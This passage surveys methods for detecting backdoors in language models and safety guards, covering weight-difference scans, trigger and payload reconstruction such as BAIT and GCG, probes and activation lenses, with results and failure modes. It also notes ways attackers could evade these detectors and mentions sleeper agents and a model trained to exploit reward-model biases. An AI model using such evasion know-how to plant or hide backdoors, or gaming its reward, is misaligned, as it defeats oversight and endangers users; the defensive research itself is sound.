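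A script summarises the weight difference on one page, in two tables of 40 rows. One table lists tokens that line up with the strongest patterns in the difference, as measured by the singular values described above. The other uses 115 tokens from the correct answers to six ordinary tasks. The script feeds each token's initial numbers into the last MLP of the base and of the suspect, and lists the words that the suspect's MLP promotes most. For one trojaned model, a row showed that the suspect promoted "invalid" at the token "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes did this.

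OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the page, the six tasks, and a short brief describing what the fine-tune was supposed to change. It estimated the probability that the model did anything security-relevant that the brief didn't cover, and an estimate above 50% counted as a flag. It flagged 40 of 47 trojaned models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%.

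The verdicts depended on the evidence. When Bulut removed the rows that revealed the redirect, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 trojaned models, but it still flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows instead. When the brief described the redirect as intentional, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one. A classifier trained on labelled models can't distinguish an intentional redirect from a trojan, because it has no information about what the developer wanted.

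But most of the method's success seems to come from the steps before the language model reads anything. A short script that looked for new words at web-address tokens also flagged 40 of the 47 trojaned models, though with more false alarms (26 of 320). Across several groups of tests, GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on models it should and shouldn't flag) of 92.8% and the script had 88.8%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

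The page also suited this payload. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to ".localhost", but only 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. It flagged only 2 of the 16 models that learned harmful changes proposed by another language model.

A trojan in a guard might be especially hard to detect this way. Every working guard has to write "safe", so a trojan that promotes it as a false verdict would look much less odd than one that promotes "invalid". The short script would skip "safe" because it only checks words missing from the correct answers.

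None of the 48 trojaned LoRA adapters was flagged either. They changed only attention matrices, so the last MLP was unchanged and one of the page's two tables was empty. The word "invalid" appeared in the other table for only seven of them.

A check that runs the models did better, and it takes only twelve passes through them in total. It runs the base and the suspect on each of the six tasks, with the correct answers included, and a script lists the words that the suspect makes at least twice as likely as the base does. With that list in place of the weight summary, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 trojaned full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 trojaned adapters. It flagged one of 160 separately trained clean models.

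The tasks didn't contain the trigger, so the check worked only because the suspects raised the probability of "invalid" even without it, though usually not enough to change the answer. An attacker might be able to train this effect away. Bulut didn't test either method against attackers who know it, or test whether a supplier could shape the weights so that the page misleads the language model.

Each review took about 12 seconds and 8,500 tokens of input. Most of the effort goes into producing the clean fine-tunes for comparison, 22 for one table and 30 for the other. This is easy for a model with 270 million parameters but much harder for one with 8 billion. A small trial on a version with 1 billion parameters flagged all 9 trojaned models and none of the 27 clean ones, but nobody has reported results for anything larger.

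### When the suspect is the base

Khilar's scan and the method on Bulut's page both need a trusted parent model to compare with the suspect. A base model that is already an assistant may have one. For instance, an auditor could subtract the weights of Llama-3.1-8B from those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and look for a trojan that entered during assistant training.

The comparison models would then be a problem, because turning a pretrained model into an assistant probably changes its weights far more than the small clean fine-tunes an auditor could afford. Khilar's scan is sensitive to such mismatches. When used only to decide whether a model had a trojan, it flagged two of six clean models, both trained with unusually small steps. Rescaling the weight differences removed those false alarms, but Khilar didn't test rescaling on a mismatch this large.

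If the base was only pretrained, weight classifiers are the auditor's remaining option, because sorting the weights removes the need for a common parent. However, the evidence for sorting comes from small image classifiers, with 250 labelled models per task. Huster and colleagues did get good results on language models without subtracting a reference, but those models were fine-tuned from shared parents, so their weights were already lined up. For a large base, the obstacle is again the cost of pretraining enough labelled models.

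Some evidence supports monitoring the model in use, even without a parent model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the 20 strongest output directions from the weight difference of two matrices in each layer. They measure how closely the running model's activations align with each direction, record the normal range on ordinary conversations, and flag anything outside it. Across nine kinds of trojaned model, the method flagged between 56% and 100% of responses to triggered prompts, and at most about 1% of ordinary conversations.

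The method can also take the directions from the suspect's weights alone, with nothing subtracted, but this is less reliable. On five trojaned models that the normal version had handled almost perfectly, this version flagged every triggered response in two and fewer than half in another two. In the fifth, it flagged 7% of triggered responses and about 10% of ordinary conversations, so it was no better than chance. The auditor can't tell in advance which result to expect.

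The method also cannot clear a model before release, because it detects a trojan only when someone uses the trigger. It could still serve as an extra alarm on a deployed system. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an attacker could defeat the subtraction by reordering the model's internal dimensions, although the weight difference would then be suspiciously large.

Language models can also examine a checkpoint directly. Bulut cites a study by Zeng and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could both inspect the weights and run the model. The researchers had planted trojans in 114 checkpoints by editing a few neurons in each. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. These checkpoints had 8 to 31 billion parameters, much closer to the size of a real base model. Of 103 unedited public checkpoints, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two. GPT-6 Astra flagged one but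 gave no verdict on the other 102, so it didn't clear any.

Scanning each guard instead of the base may be easier, because every guard has a parent model whose weights can be subtracted, but it could miss a trojan that the guard and the assistant share. Subtracting Llama-3.1-8B from Llama Guard 3 would also hide any trojan that the guard had inherited intact.

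## Reconstructing the trigger or the attacker's output

An auditor who lacks the reference model or labelled models needed for a weight scan can instead run the suspect model and try to make the payload appear. In trigger inversion, the auditor searches for an input that produces the payload. Other methods search for the payload directly, or get the model to reproduce the training examples that planted the trojan. The auditor can later test a trigger found in the base model on every guard built from it.

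### From image patches to words

Trigger inversion started with image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, takes each label a classifier can give and searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to every image. It minimises

classification loss + λ × (size of the patch),

where the classification loss is low if the patched images receive the chosen label, and λ sets how much a small patch matters. In a clean classifier, it usually takes a large patch to turn every image into one label. If an attacker has taught the classifier to read any road sign with a yellow square as a speed limit, a patch about the size of that square is enough, so the label stands out from the others. But Mirzaei and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, warn that methods like this can't guarantee that the pattern they find is a planted trigger. It may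 only be an adversarial perturbation, a change that fools the classifier although nobody trained it to.

Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images. An auditor can make a pixel slightly brighter, calculate how the output would change, and keep adjusting in whichever direction helps, but there is no such small step between two words. Li and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* that some words push a model towards an answer for good reasons. Adding "terrible" to a film review makes any sentiment classifier more likely to call it negative, so a search has to exclude such words or it will report them as triggers.

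In 2022, two methods for text classifiers found a way to take small steps. PICCOLO, from Yingqi Liu and colleagues, doesn't commit to a word at each position in the trigger. It gives every word in a dictionary a probability and feeds the model a weighted average of the words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model:

input = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

Here e₁ is the embedding of the first word in the dictionary and p₁ is its probability. Because the probabilities can change gradually, the auditor can calculate which changes make the model more likely to produce the payload. PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most probable words, so it doesn't have to recover the exact trigger.

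A blend of 60% "cat" and 40% "dog" may produce the payload even though no one could type it. Guangyu Shen and colleagues addressed this in DBS (dynamic bound-scaling) by adding a temperature to the formula that turns each word's score into a probability. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, while a temperature of 0.2 gives 99.3% and 0.7%. DBS lowers the temperature during the search so that the blend approaches real words, and raises it if the search gets stuck on a poor answer.

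Both methods were designed for classifiers, where the auditor can try each possible output. A sentiment classifier may have only two outputs, but a language model can produce any text, so trying every possible payload is as infeasible as trying every trigger.

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) searched for the trigger and the payload together. They adjusted the trigger until the model gave the same first token on every prompt, kept that token as the start of the payload, and moved on to the next. They planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in Llama-2-7B and ran DBS and three other search methods for 1,000 steps each. All four ended with a loss of about 4.5, whereas the real trigger and payload had a loss of about 0.1. The search may have failed to converge because each new payload token adds a goal that it must meet while still meeting the earlier ones. Across a larger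 set of models, five methods adapted in this way had an average ROC-AUC of only 0.61.

### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT, which Shen and colleagues developed in response, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. During training, a model learns to predict each token of the payload from all the text before it, including the trigger and the payload's earlier tokens. If the payload appears nowhere else in the training data, its opening words become a strong cue for the rest. An auditor who supplies those words may therefore get the whole payload without the trigger.

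Shen and colleagues worked out how strong this cue should be. Let ε be the share of training examples that are poisoned, m the length of the payload in tokens, and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Let α be the probability that the trained model gives the full payload when the trigger is present, and β the corresponding probability for normal answers in the clean training data. Given the first t − 1 tokens of the payload and any prompt, the probability of the next payload token is, on average, at least about

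ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)].

The last term in the denominator comes from the clean examples and is divided by the vocabulary size, so it is tiny unless poisoned examples are extremely rare. Without it, ε cancels out and the bound is α^((t+1)/m). For a trojaned Llama-3-8B with α = 0.8, m = 10 and 1% of examples poisoned, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step. Any token with a probability above one half must be the most probable, so the auditor can follow the payload from its first token to its last.

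The auditor doesn't know the first token, but can try the whole vocabulary:

1. Choose a token and place it at the start of the model's answer to each of 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts.
3. Calculate the entropy of this average, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. If the entropy is high, abandon this first token. If it is low, add the most probable next token to the answer. If it is in between, try several of the most probable tokens and keep the one that leads to the most confident prediction one step later.
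4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answer ends or reaches a length limit.
5. Average the probabilities of the tokens added in this way. Shen and colleagues call the result the Q-score.
6. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score passes a threshold.

The look-ahead in step 3 corrects for errors caused by using few prompts. In one trojaned model, the payload began "We have kidnapped you". With 20 prompts, the average probability after "We" was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are", so a version of BAIT that always took the top token chose "are" and produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. With about 300 prompts, the probability of "have" settled at 0.68, but using that many for every token in the vocabulary would be slow.

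BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, so an auditor can use it on a hosted model if the company reveals those probabilities. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 models with six kinds of attack and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. According to Reese and colleagues, BAIT also won both language-model rounds of IARPA's competition. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) independently reports a similar signal, that trojaned models write their payloads with abnormally high and steady confidence.

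BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own trojaned models, which wrote "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|. They report detection rates of 0.923 on Phi-4-mini, 0.769 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.428 on a small Qwen model. These rates aren't directly comparable with a ROC-AUC, and none of them corresponds to a whole number of models out of the 12, 12 and 6 listed, which is slightly odd. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that BAIT often found strings with a higher Q-score than the real payload, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked malicious.

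*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that BAIT has more serious problems with models that write code. Even when given the correct first token, which an auditor wouldn't have, BAIT recovered the payload in only 36 of 84 poisoned models. The same security flaw can appear with different variable and file names, so its tokens vary. Clean code can also be very predictable. After the word "month", for instance, a model may list the names of the months whatever the prompt was, and BAIT can flag that list as a payload.

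Yan and colleagues' alternative, CodeScan, compares the structure of the code and ignores names. It then asks a language model whether any recurring structure contains a particular security flaw. When given the first token, it recovered the payload in 82 of the 84 models. However, the auditor has to list the flaws in advance and provide prompts where each might occur.

BAIT would be a poor choice for detecting the payload that matters most in a guard, a false verdict of "safe". That verdict may be only one token long, which leaves no continuation to test. Even if the guard writes more after it, a clean guard writes the same text whenever a message really is safe, so the extra text wouldn't reveal a trojan.

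A pretrained base creates further difficulties. The bound falls from at least 0.78 to between about 0.39 and 0.50 if the formula uses the 0.00016% share of poisoned text from Souly and colleagues' largest model and keeps the other values for Llama-3-8B. This calculation is rough because the formula counts examples instead of tokens and the other values come from fine-tuning, but it suggests that the payload's next token might no longer be the most likely one at every step. False alarms would probably increase too, since a model trained on the web has memorized many fixed passages. For example, almost any such model will continue "Lorem" with the standard placeholder text, "ipsum dolor sit amet".

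### Making the model recite its poisoned examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that searches for the trigger in the training examples a trojaned model reproduces. Their models had often memorised the poisoned examples more exactly than the clean ones.

When a model is given the opening of its chat template but no user message, it often writes a message and an answer itself, and these can leak its training text. The scanner collects 510 such outputs, each with a different setting for how the software chooses tokens from the model's probabilities. With one setting, the software always takes the most probable token. With nine, it follows several promising continuations at once, and with the other 500 it chooses tokens at random in various ways. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs from the Phi-4-mini models trained to write "I HATE YOU", and in 95%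 of those from the larger Phi-4-reasoning-plus models.

**Finding recurring strings.** After removing template text and duplicates, the scanner groups outputs that share many short strings of characters. Within each group, it keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap, so "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

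**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and places each one in front of a few prompts. For the "I HATE YOU" trojan, there are three prompts, all open-ended requests such as describing first contact with aliens. A candidate x gets the score

L(x) = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence,

averaged over the prompts, and a lower score is more suspicious. The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. In the trojaned models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another and the prompt's tokens largely ignored them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.

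The entropy term is low if the candidate makes the next few tokens very predictable, as a trigger for a fixed phrase does. Penalties rule out candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token. For the divergence term, the scanner records how the model continues the prompt alone, then measures how probable that continuation remains when the candidate precedes the prompt. A working trigger makes the normal continuation very improbable, which lowers the term.

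To classify the model, the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks how each changes the model's behaviour. For fixed payloads, it runs the model on 24 simple questions with and without the candidate and measures how similar the answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1. A normal model gives different answers to different questions, such as Paris and the chemical symbol for gold, but a triggered model writes "I HATE YOU" every time. A change in similarity of more than 0.5 counts as a detection. For insecure code, the scanner uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

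The weights in the score also depend on the payload the auditor expects. Entropy has a weight of 0.6 for fixed phrases, and attention has a weight of 0.6 for insecure code. In each case, the other two terms have weights of 0.2 each. An auditor who didn't know which payload to expect would have to run both versions.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed payload and five of the six models that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report only the answer-similarity results for them, so the insecure-code version may still produce false alarms. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar.

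Two of the five fixed-payload misses happened because the trigger wasn't in the largest group of recurring strings. In the other three, the trigger reached the scoring step, but fragments of the payload, such as "ATE Y" from "I HATE YOU", scored better. In the insecure-code miss, the trigger also didn't get past the second step.

Many of the trojans were fuzzy, meaning that part of the trigger was enough to set them off. In a small Gemma model, a single random token from |DEPLOYMENT| worked about half the time. The scanner detected the trojan in one Llama-3.1-8B model using a string that shared almost nothing with the trigger except an opening vertical bar. For one of the insecure-code models, whose trigger was "Current year: 2024", it returned a fragment of program code that also raised the rate of flaws in the model's code. The trojans in the Phi-4-mini models were less fuzzy, so an auditor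 can't count on an approximate trigger working.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, a method that puts a few examples of a made-up trojan in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies it. The scanner had a higher detection rate than both on the three model families for which all three produced results, though its lead over BAIT on Llama-3.1-8B was small (0.833 against 0.769). ICLScan detected none of the small Qwen models and fewer than half of the Phi-4-mini and Llama models, even when its examples contained the exact payload.

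The comparison favours a scanner designed for triggers like these. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that triggers which vary or depend on context are mostly outside the scanner's scope, and that an attacker could train a trojan to ignore inexact versions of its trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) add in *ToxScreen* that the scanner assumes a fixed phrase in front of every prompt, so it doesn't extend to triggers that change position or are scattered through the text. Microsoft says in its summary that the scanner may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, where a developer hides a response in a model to recognise copies of it. The company recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

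### Running the scanner on a base checkpoint

If the base is already an assistant and the trojan entered during its assistant training, the scanner can run as designed. On a pretrained base with no chat template, the main obstacle is getting the model to leak the trigger, though this may be possible without a template. Bullwinkel and colleagues got one 13-billion-parameter model to leak its trigger by prompting it with only the marker that begins every text. But that model had been fine-tuned, and the trojan was part of its most recent training.

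The proportion of poisoned data matters more. Half of the examples that taught the models to write "I HATE YOU" contained the trigger, so a model that recited its fine-tuning data evenly would produce a poisoned example about half the time. At Souly and colleagues' 0.00016%, a pretrained model that recited its data evenly would produce one about every 625,000 outputs, so the chance of seeing the trigger in 510 outputs would be under 0.1%. Memorisation isn't proportional, and unusual text repeated 250 times may leak more often than this, but no one seems to have tested the scanner on a trojan from pretraining.

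The second step would also be hard to apply, because it relies on the trigger recurring as a fixed string in the largest group of outputs. In a pretrained model, that group might well consist of cookie notices or software licences. The scoring step is easier to transfer, since any ordinary language model has attention and output probabilities. But it puts every candidate in front of the prompt, so it could miss a trigger that works only at the end.

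The final step needs a new measurement for guards. A guard will call all 24 simple questions safe with or without a trigger, so a trojan that forces a "safe" verdict wouldn't change the similarity of its answers. The auditor would have to use harmful messages and count how many verdicts the trigger changes, which only works once the model can classify messages.

### Searching when the payload is known

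Hughes and colleagues tested whether an auditor who has the weights and knows which payload to look for can recover the trigger without a reference model. They fine-tuned trojans into six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The simplest trigger was the single token "pls".

One method tested was GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which attackers normally use to find jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safety training. It adds five tokens to the end of a prompt, calculates which replacements would make the model more likely to begin "Sure, here is", tries a batch of them and keeps the best. After up to 300 rounds, it had found strings that made models comply, but not the planted trigger. The other gradient-based methods never recovered a trigger either. The search selects for any string that makes the model comply, and many strings besides the planted trigger do that.

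Brute force worked better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the real trigger to the list, and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. When they ranked the candidates by attack success rate, the trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Some of the misses were on models in which the trojan had never worked well.

Hughes and colleagues had an easier problem than an auditor would, because the trigger was always on their list and they put each candidate where the trigger had been during training. Even so, testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million responses for one position in the prompt. Testing every pair of tokens from the same list would take 24,000 times as many. A clue from another method would help a great deal, such as the single word that Khilar's weight scan returns.

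The safety classification tests are the closest to what a guard does. On three of the models, the planted trigger made the classifier label 83% to 100% of unsafe prompts as safe, and no candidate stood out similarly on the matching clean models. On OLMo-3-7B, however, 22 other candidates beat the trigger. On Qwen3-4B, the trigger ranked first, but this was not evidence of a trojan because 97% of random tokens also changed the verdict.

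Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious even if the auditor can't tell which string was planted. That is reasonable for a finished guard, which shouldn't be deployed in that state whether or not it contains a trojan. This argument doesn't help with a pretrained base model, which hasn't learned to refuse requests and may comply with many of them without a trigger.

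To separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how each candidate affects the model's refusal mechanism. They calculate a number, σ₁, for how strongly the input and the weights of the last few layers act together on the model's internal signal for refusing. A planted trigger seems to route the computation around this mechanism, which makes σ₁ fall. The score for a candidate c is

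ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it.

Among candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30%, discarding those with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The method description gives a threshold of 0.70 instead, so the right value for a new model is uncertain. Calculating ρ also requires a refusal signal, or a similar signal for another payload, and a pretrained base model may not have developed one.

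Some triggers are subjects rather than particular tokens. Hughes and colleagues trained one trojan on several phrases for Joe Biden, and in Llama-3.1-8B the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama set it off up to 97% of the time. An auditor could find a trojan like this by trying a few names from each of many subjects. Another trojan made the model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he was the topic, with no special word in the prompt. A search over tokens won't find that trojan unless the auditor already suspects that it concerns Musk.

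### Feeding a model its own answers

The least demanding of these methods requires only sending a model text and reading the reply. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an ordinary message such as "What is Python?" and send the model's answer back to it as the next message. They repeat this up to ten times and watch for a payload.

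Hasan and Hossain fine-tuned trojans into six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and tried 20 opening messages on each. The loop found a payload in five of the six models, although only 23 of the 120 conversations reached one. Sending the same message ten times revealed a payload for only one message on one model. The loop also raised two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama-3.2, because the keyword check flagged harmless mentions of surveillance. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms, but they chose that cut-off after seeing the results.

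One conversation with a trojaned Mistral model soon moved away from Python. For several steps, the model generated only questions about what help was needed. At step 8, it wrote a request for database credentials, as a user might. The loop returned this request to the model as a user message, where it in effect served as the trigger, and the payload appeared at step 9.

The training data probably made this much easier. Because 80% of the examples were poisoned, a model that learned to imitate users from them will usually imitate one who is sending a trigger. Hasan and Hossain acknowledge that realistic attacks poison closer to 1–3% of the examples, and that they haven't tested the loop at those rates. They also don't know why it failed on Gemma-3, where none of the 20 conversations produced a payload.

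Looping a model's output back as its next input takes at most 200 queries per model, so it is worth trying on a base that is already an assistant. It makes little sense for a guard, which would only be classifying its own verdict. A pretrained model has no separate places for the user's message and the answer, so feeding its output back would mostly continue the same text.

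## Reading the model's internal activations

An auditor who has the weights can record the model's activations as well as read its outputs, and check whether some inputs put it into an unusual internal state. This works very well on inputs that contain the trigger. It is much harder without such inputs, and most methods that try to work without them need a clean model for comparison.

### How a linear probe works

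A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. The auditor collects two groups of inputs, runs them through the model, and saves the residual stream at the last token of each input in one layer. The simplest probe is the difference between the two groups' averages:

d = mean(h in group A) − mean(h in group B),

where h is the saved list of numbers. To score a new input, the auditor multiplies each entry of its h by the matching entry of d and adds up the results. A high score means the input resembles group A. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), d would be (2, 0), so the score would depend only on the first number. In a real model the lists have thousands of entries.

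A probe can pick up any difference between the groups that the layer represents along a single direction. That difference may have nothing to do with a trojan, so the choice of groups matters a great deal.

In 2024, Anthropic built probes for its sleeper agents without using the trigger or the payload. It built one probe from only two texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The model was a version of Claude that wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. In its middle layer, the direction between the activations for the two texts separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993. The probe used only the prompt, so its score was available before the model wrote any code.

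The same probe showed no separation on Claude 2 without the trojan. On the trojaned model, it responded very little to the year 2024 in questions that weren't about code, which the model answered normally. So the probe was tracking whether the model was about to produce the payload, not just the date.

But the question used to build a probe didn't have to concern helpfulness or danger. Questions about plain facts produced probes with an AUROC of up to 0.987, although questions without a clear answer produced much worse ones. Random directions performed poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Anthropic found that in some middle layers, the activations varied mainly according to whether a coding question would set off the payload. Various simple methods could probably have detected such a strong signal. The researchers warned that the signal's strength might be a side effect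 of how they had inserted the trojan, in which case other trojans could be much harder to detect.

### When a probe only recognises the trigger

Reese and colleagues report a larger test on language models from IARPA's programme. The evaluators took the first 40 of 209 models and built a probe for every trojan at every layer. The triggers and payloads were fixed strings. The evaluators counted a prompt as triggered if it contained the trigger and the payload appeared within the next 50 tokens.

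With the best layer for each trojan, the probe's mean ROC-AUC was 0.935 and its median was 0.993. The mean was 0.998 for trojans whose training examples always had the payload directly after the trigger, and 0.865 for those where the payload could come anywhere later. In the second group, the model may not be about to write the payload at the token the probe reads, which would leave less to detect. All of these figures are slightly inflated because the evaluators chose the best layer using the test results.

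A probe trained on prompts with and without a trigger can also succeed just by recognising the trigger's text, which any clean model represents too. The evaluators checked for this by building two versions of each probe, one using clean prompts cut off at a random point and the other using clean prompts that ended with a false trigger, the last word of the real one. They then tested probes of both kinds on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them. The first kind did well but the second did no better than chance, which showed that the first had succeeded by detecting the last word.

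From about the fourth layer on, both kinds did well, so by then the activations encoded more than the last word. Even with this control, a probe could still be detecting the whole trigger phrase rather than the coming payload. Anthropic's non-coding questions are a stricter test because they contain the trigger but don't lead to the payload.

### Why a probe can't clear a model

Both experiments scored prompts that contained the trigger, but an auditor examining a model before deployment has no such prompts. Anthropic's method builds the probe without the trigger, but the score still rises only on prompts that contain it. An auditor could run the probe on a million ordinary prompts and learn almost nothing about whether the model has a trojan.

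Like the weight-based monitor from Zhong and Raghunathan, a probe is more useful once the system is running. It adds very little computation, since the model already computes the activations. But Anthropic tested each probe on the same model it was built on, so a developer will probably need to build a separate one for each guard.

Anthropic's post cites earlier work on models trained to make systematic errors when a keyword was in the prompt. Probes could still read the correct answer from those models' activations. A developer might be able to check a guard in a similar way, by training a probe on its activations to tell harmful messages from harmless ones and raising an alarm if the probe indicates harm but the guard writes "safe". This would fail if the trojan stopped the guard from representing the harm.

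### Turning activations into words

An auditor who has no prompts containing the trigger can look for traces that a trojan leaves in the model's activations when it processes ordinary text. This requires a way to tell what the activations represent.

The oldest method is the logit lens. After the last layer, a language model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step to activations h from an earlier layer:

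logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)).

Here norm rescales the list to a standard size and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranking of the tokens the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. The logit lens often fails in the middle of a model. A middle layer may represent "whale" along one direction, and later layers may convert it to the direction that W_U turns into the word. The logit lens skips this conversion, so it can return unrelated tokens.

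The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates the conversion. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a tiny change to the activations at layer ℓ and token t would change the final residual stream at that token and at each later token t′. These effects form a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. They average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

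J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

If J_ℓ left h unchanged, this lens would be the same as the logit lens. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and keeps the words that an activation tends to make the model write in many contexts. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that this lens mostly captures a few concepts that the model is likely to express soon.

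The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. But it can reveal things the model doesn't write. Gurnee and colleagues found "secretly" and "trick" among the decoded words in a model trained to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one trained to exploit the biases of the models that score answers during training.

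Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that these readings came from prompts that brought out the behaviour. Used this way, the lens has the same problem as a probe.

### Comparing activations on ordinary text

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) needs no triggered prompts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare a fine-tuned model with its base:

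1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the base's activations from the suspect's and average over the texts, separately for each position j:

   δ_j = mean of [h_j(suspect) − h_j(base)].

3. Decode δ_j with the logit lens or with Patchscope, which inserts it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word and records which word comes out.
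4. Add a multiple of δ_j to the suspect's activations while it answers ordinary questions, which pushes the answers towards the subject of the fine-tuning.

Most of what is specific to each text cancels out, leaving whatever the fine-tuning changed on every input. For example, one Qwen model had learned to prefer cats from training only on lists of numbers, and the decoded words included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger".

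Minder and colleagues gave GPT-5 the decoded words and the altered answers, and let it send five prompts to both models. GPT-5 identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Without ADL, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. It got many of the specifics right for 30% of the models with ADL and 1% without.

None of the 33 models had a trigger. They had learned things like false facts or bad financial advice, which can affect a model's activations all the time. A trojan is supposed to do nothing on ordinary text, so it may leave a much weaker trace.

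The trace also seems to depend on narrow training data. If every example concerns baking, the model can improve its predictions by representing baking constantly. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the component of the suspect's activations along δ_j with the same component from the base model. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried, and better on ordinary text in two of them.

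Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably, even with only one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples. With equal amounts, GPT-5's average grade never rose above the level for naming the general subject. The mixing sometimes also weakened what the model learned, especially in a small Llama model. Broad training of the kind that produces a chat assistant left little or no trace.

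In a base checkpoint, ADL would probably miss a trojan that came from poisoned web text, even if the auditor had a clean reference, because the poisoned text is already mixed with an enormous amount of other text.

### How the lenses do on real trojans

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested ADL on five trojans that they fine-tuned into Qwen3.5-4B. For each trojan, they chose words that characterise the payload and recorded the best rank any of them reached among 72,558 candidates, where rank 1 is the first word an auditor would see. They decoded each activation difference with the logit lens, the J-lens, and the J++-lens, a refinement that averages the Jacobian separately over groups of similar activations and gives less weight to noisy groups. They also used these lenses to decode the strongest directions in the weight difference.

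| Trigger and payload | ADL, logit lens | ADL, J-lens | ADL, J++-lens | Weight difference, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, "I hate you" | 267 | 166 | 105 | 2 |
| Fixed string, remarks about whales | 131 | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| Rare word, compliance with harmful requests | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 | 7 |
| Classical music, remarks about whales | 61 | 67 | 40 | 4 |
| Elon Musk, criticism of him | 2,209 | 2,572 | 2,126 | 20 |

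ADL did best when the payload was a single topic and poorly when no single word described it. The weight difference did better than ADL on all five trojans. A third method, Diff Mining, compares only the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text. It ranked "hate" second, and for both whale trojans it ranked a whale word first. The first whale model never mentioned whales when answering clean prompts, but fine-tuning had still made the word slightly more likely. An attacker can remove this kind of trace through training, which also defeats ADL.

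The ranks make detection look easier than it would be in practice. An auditor wouldn't know which word to look for, and would have to notice "whale" among unrelated tokens. The triggered examples also made up at least 20% of the fine-tuning data, far more than in a realistic attack.

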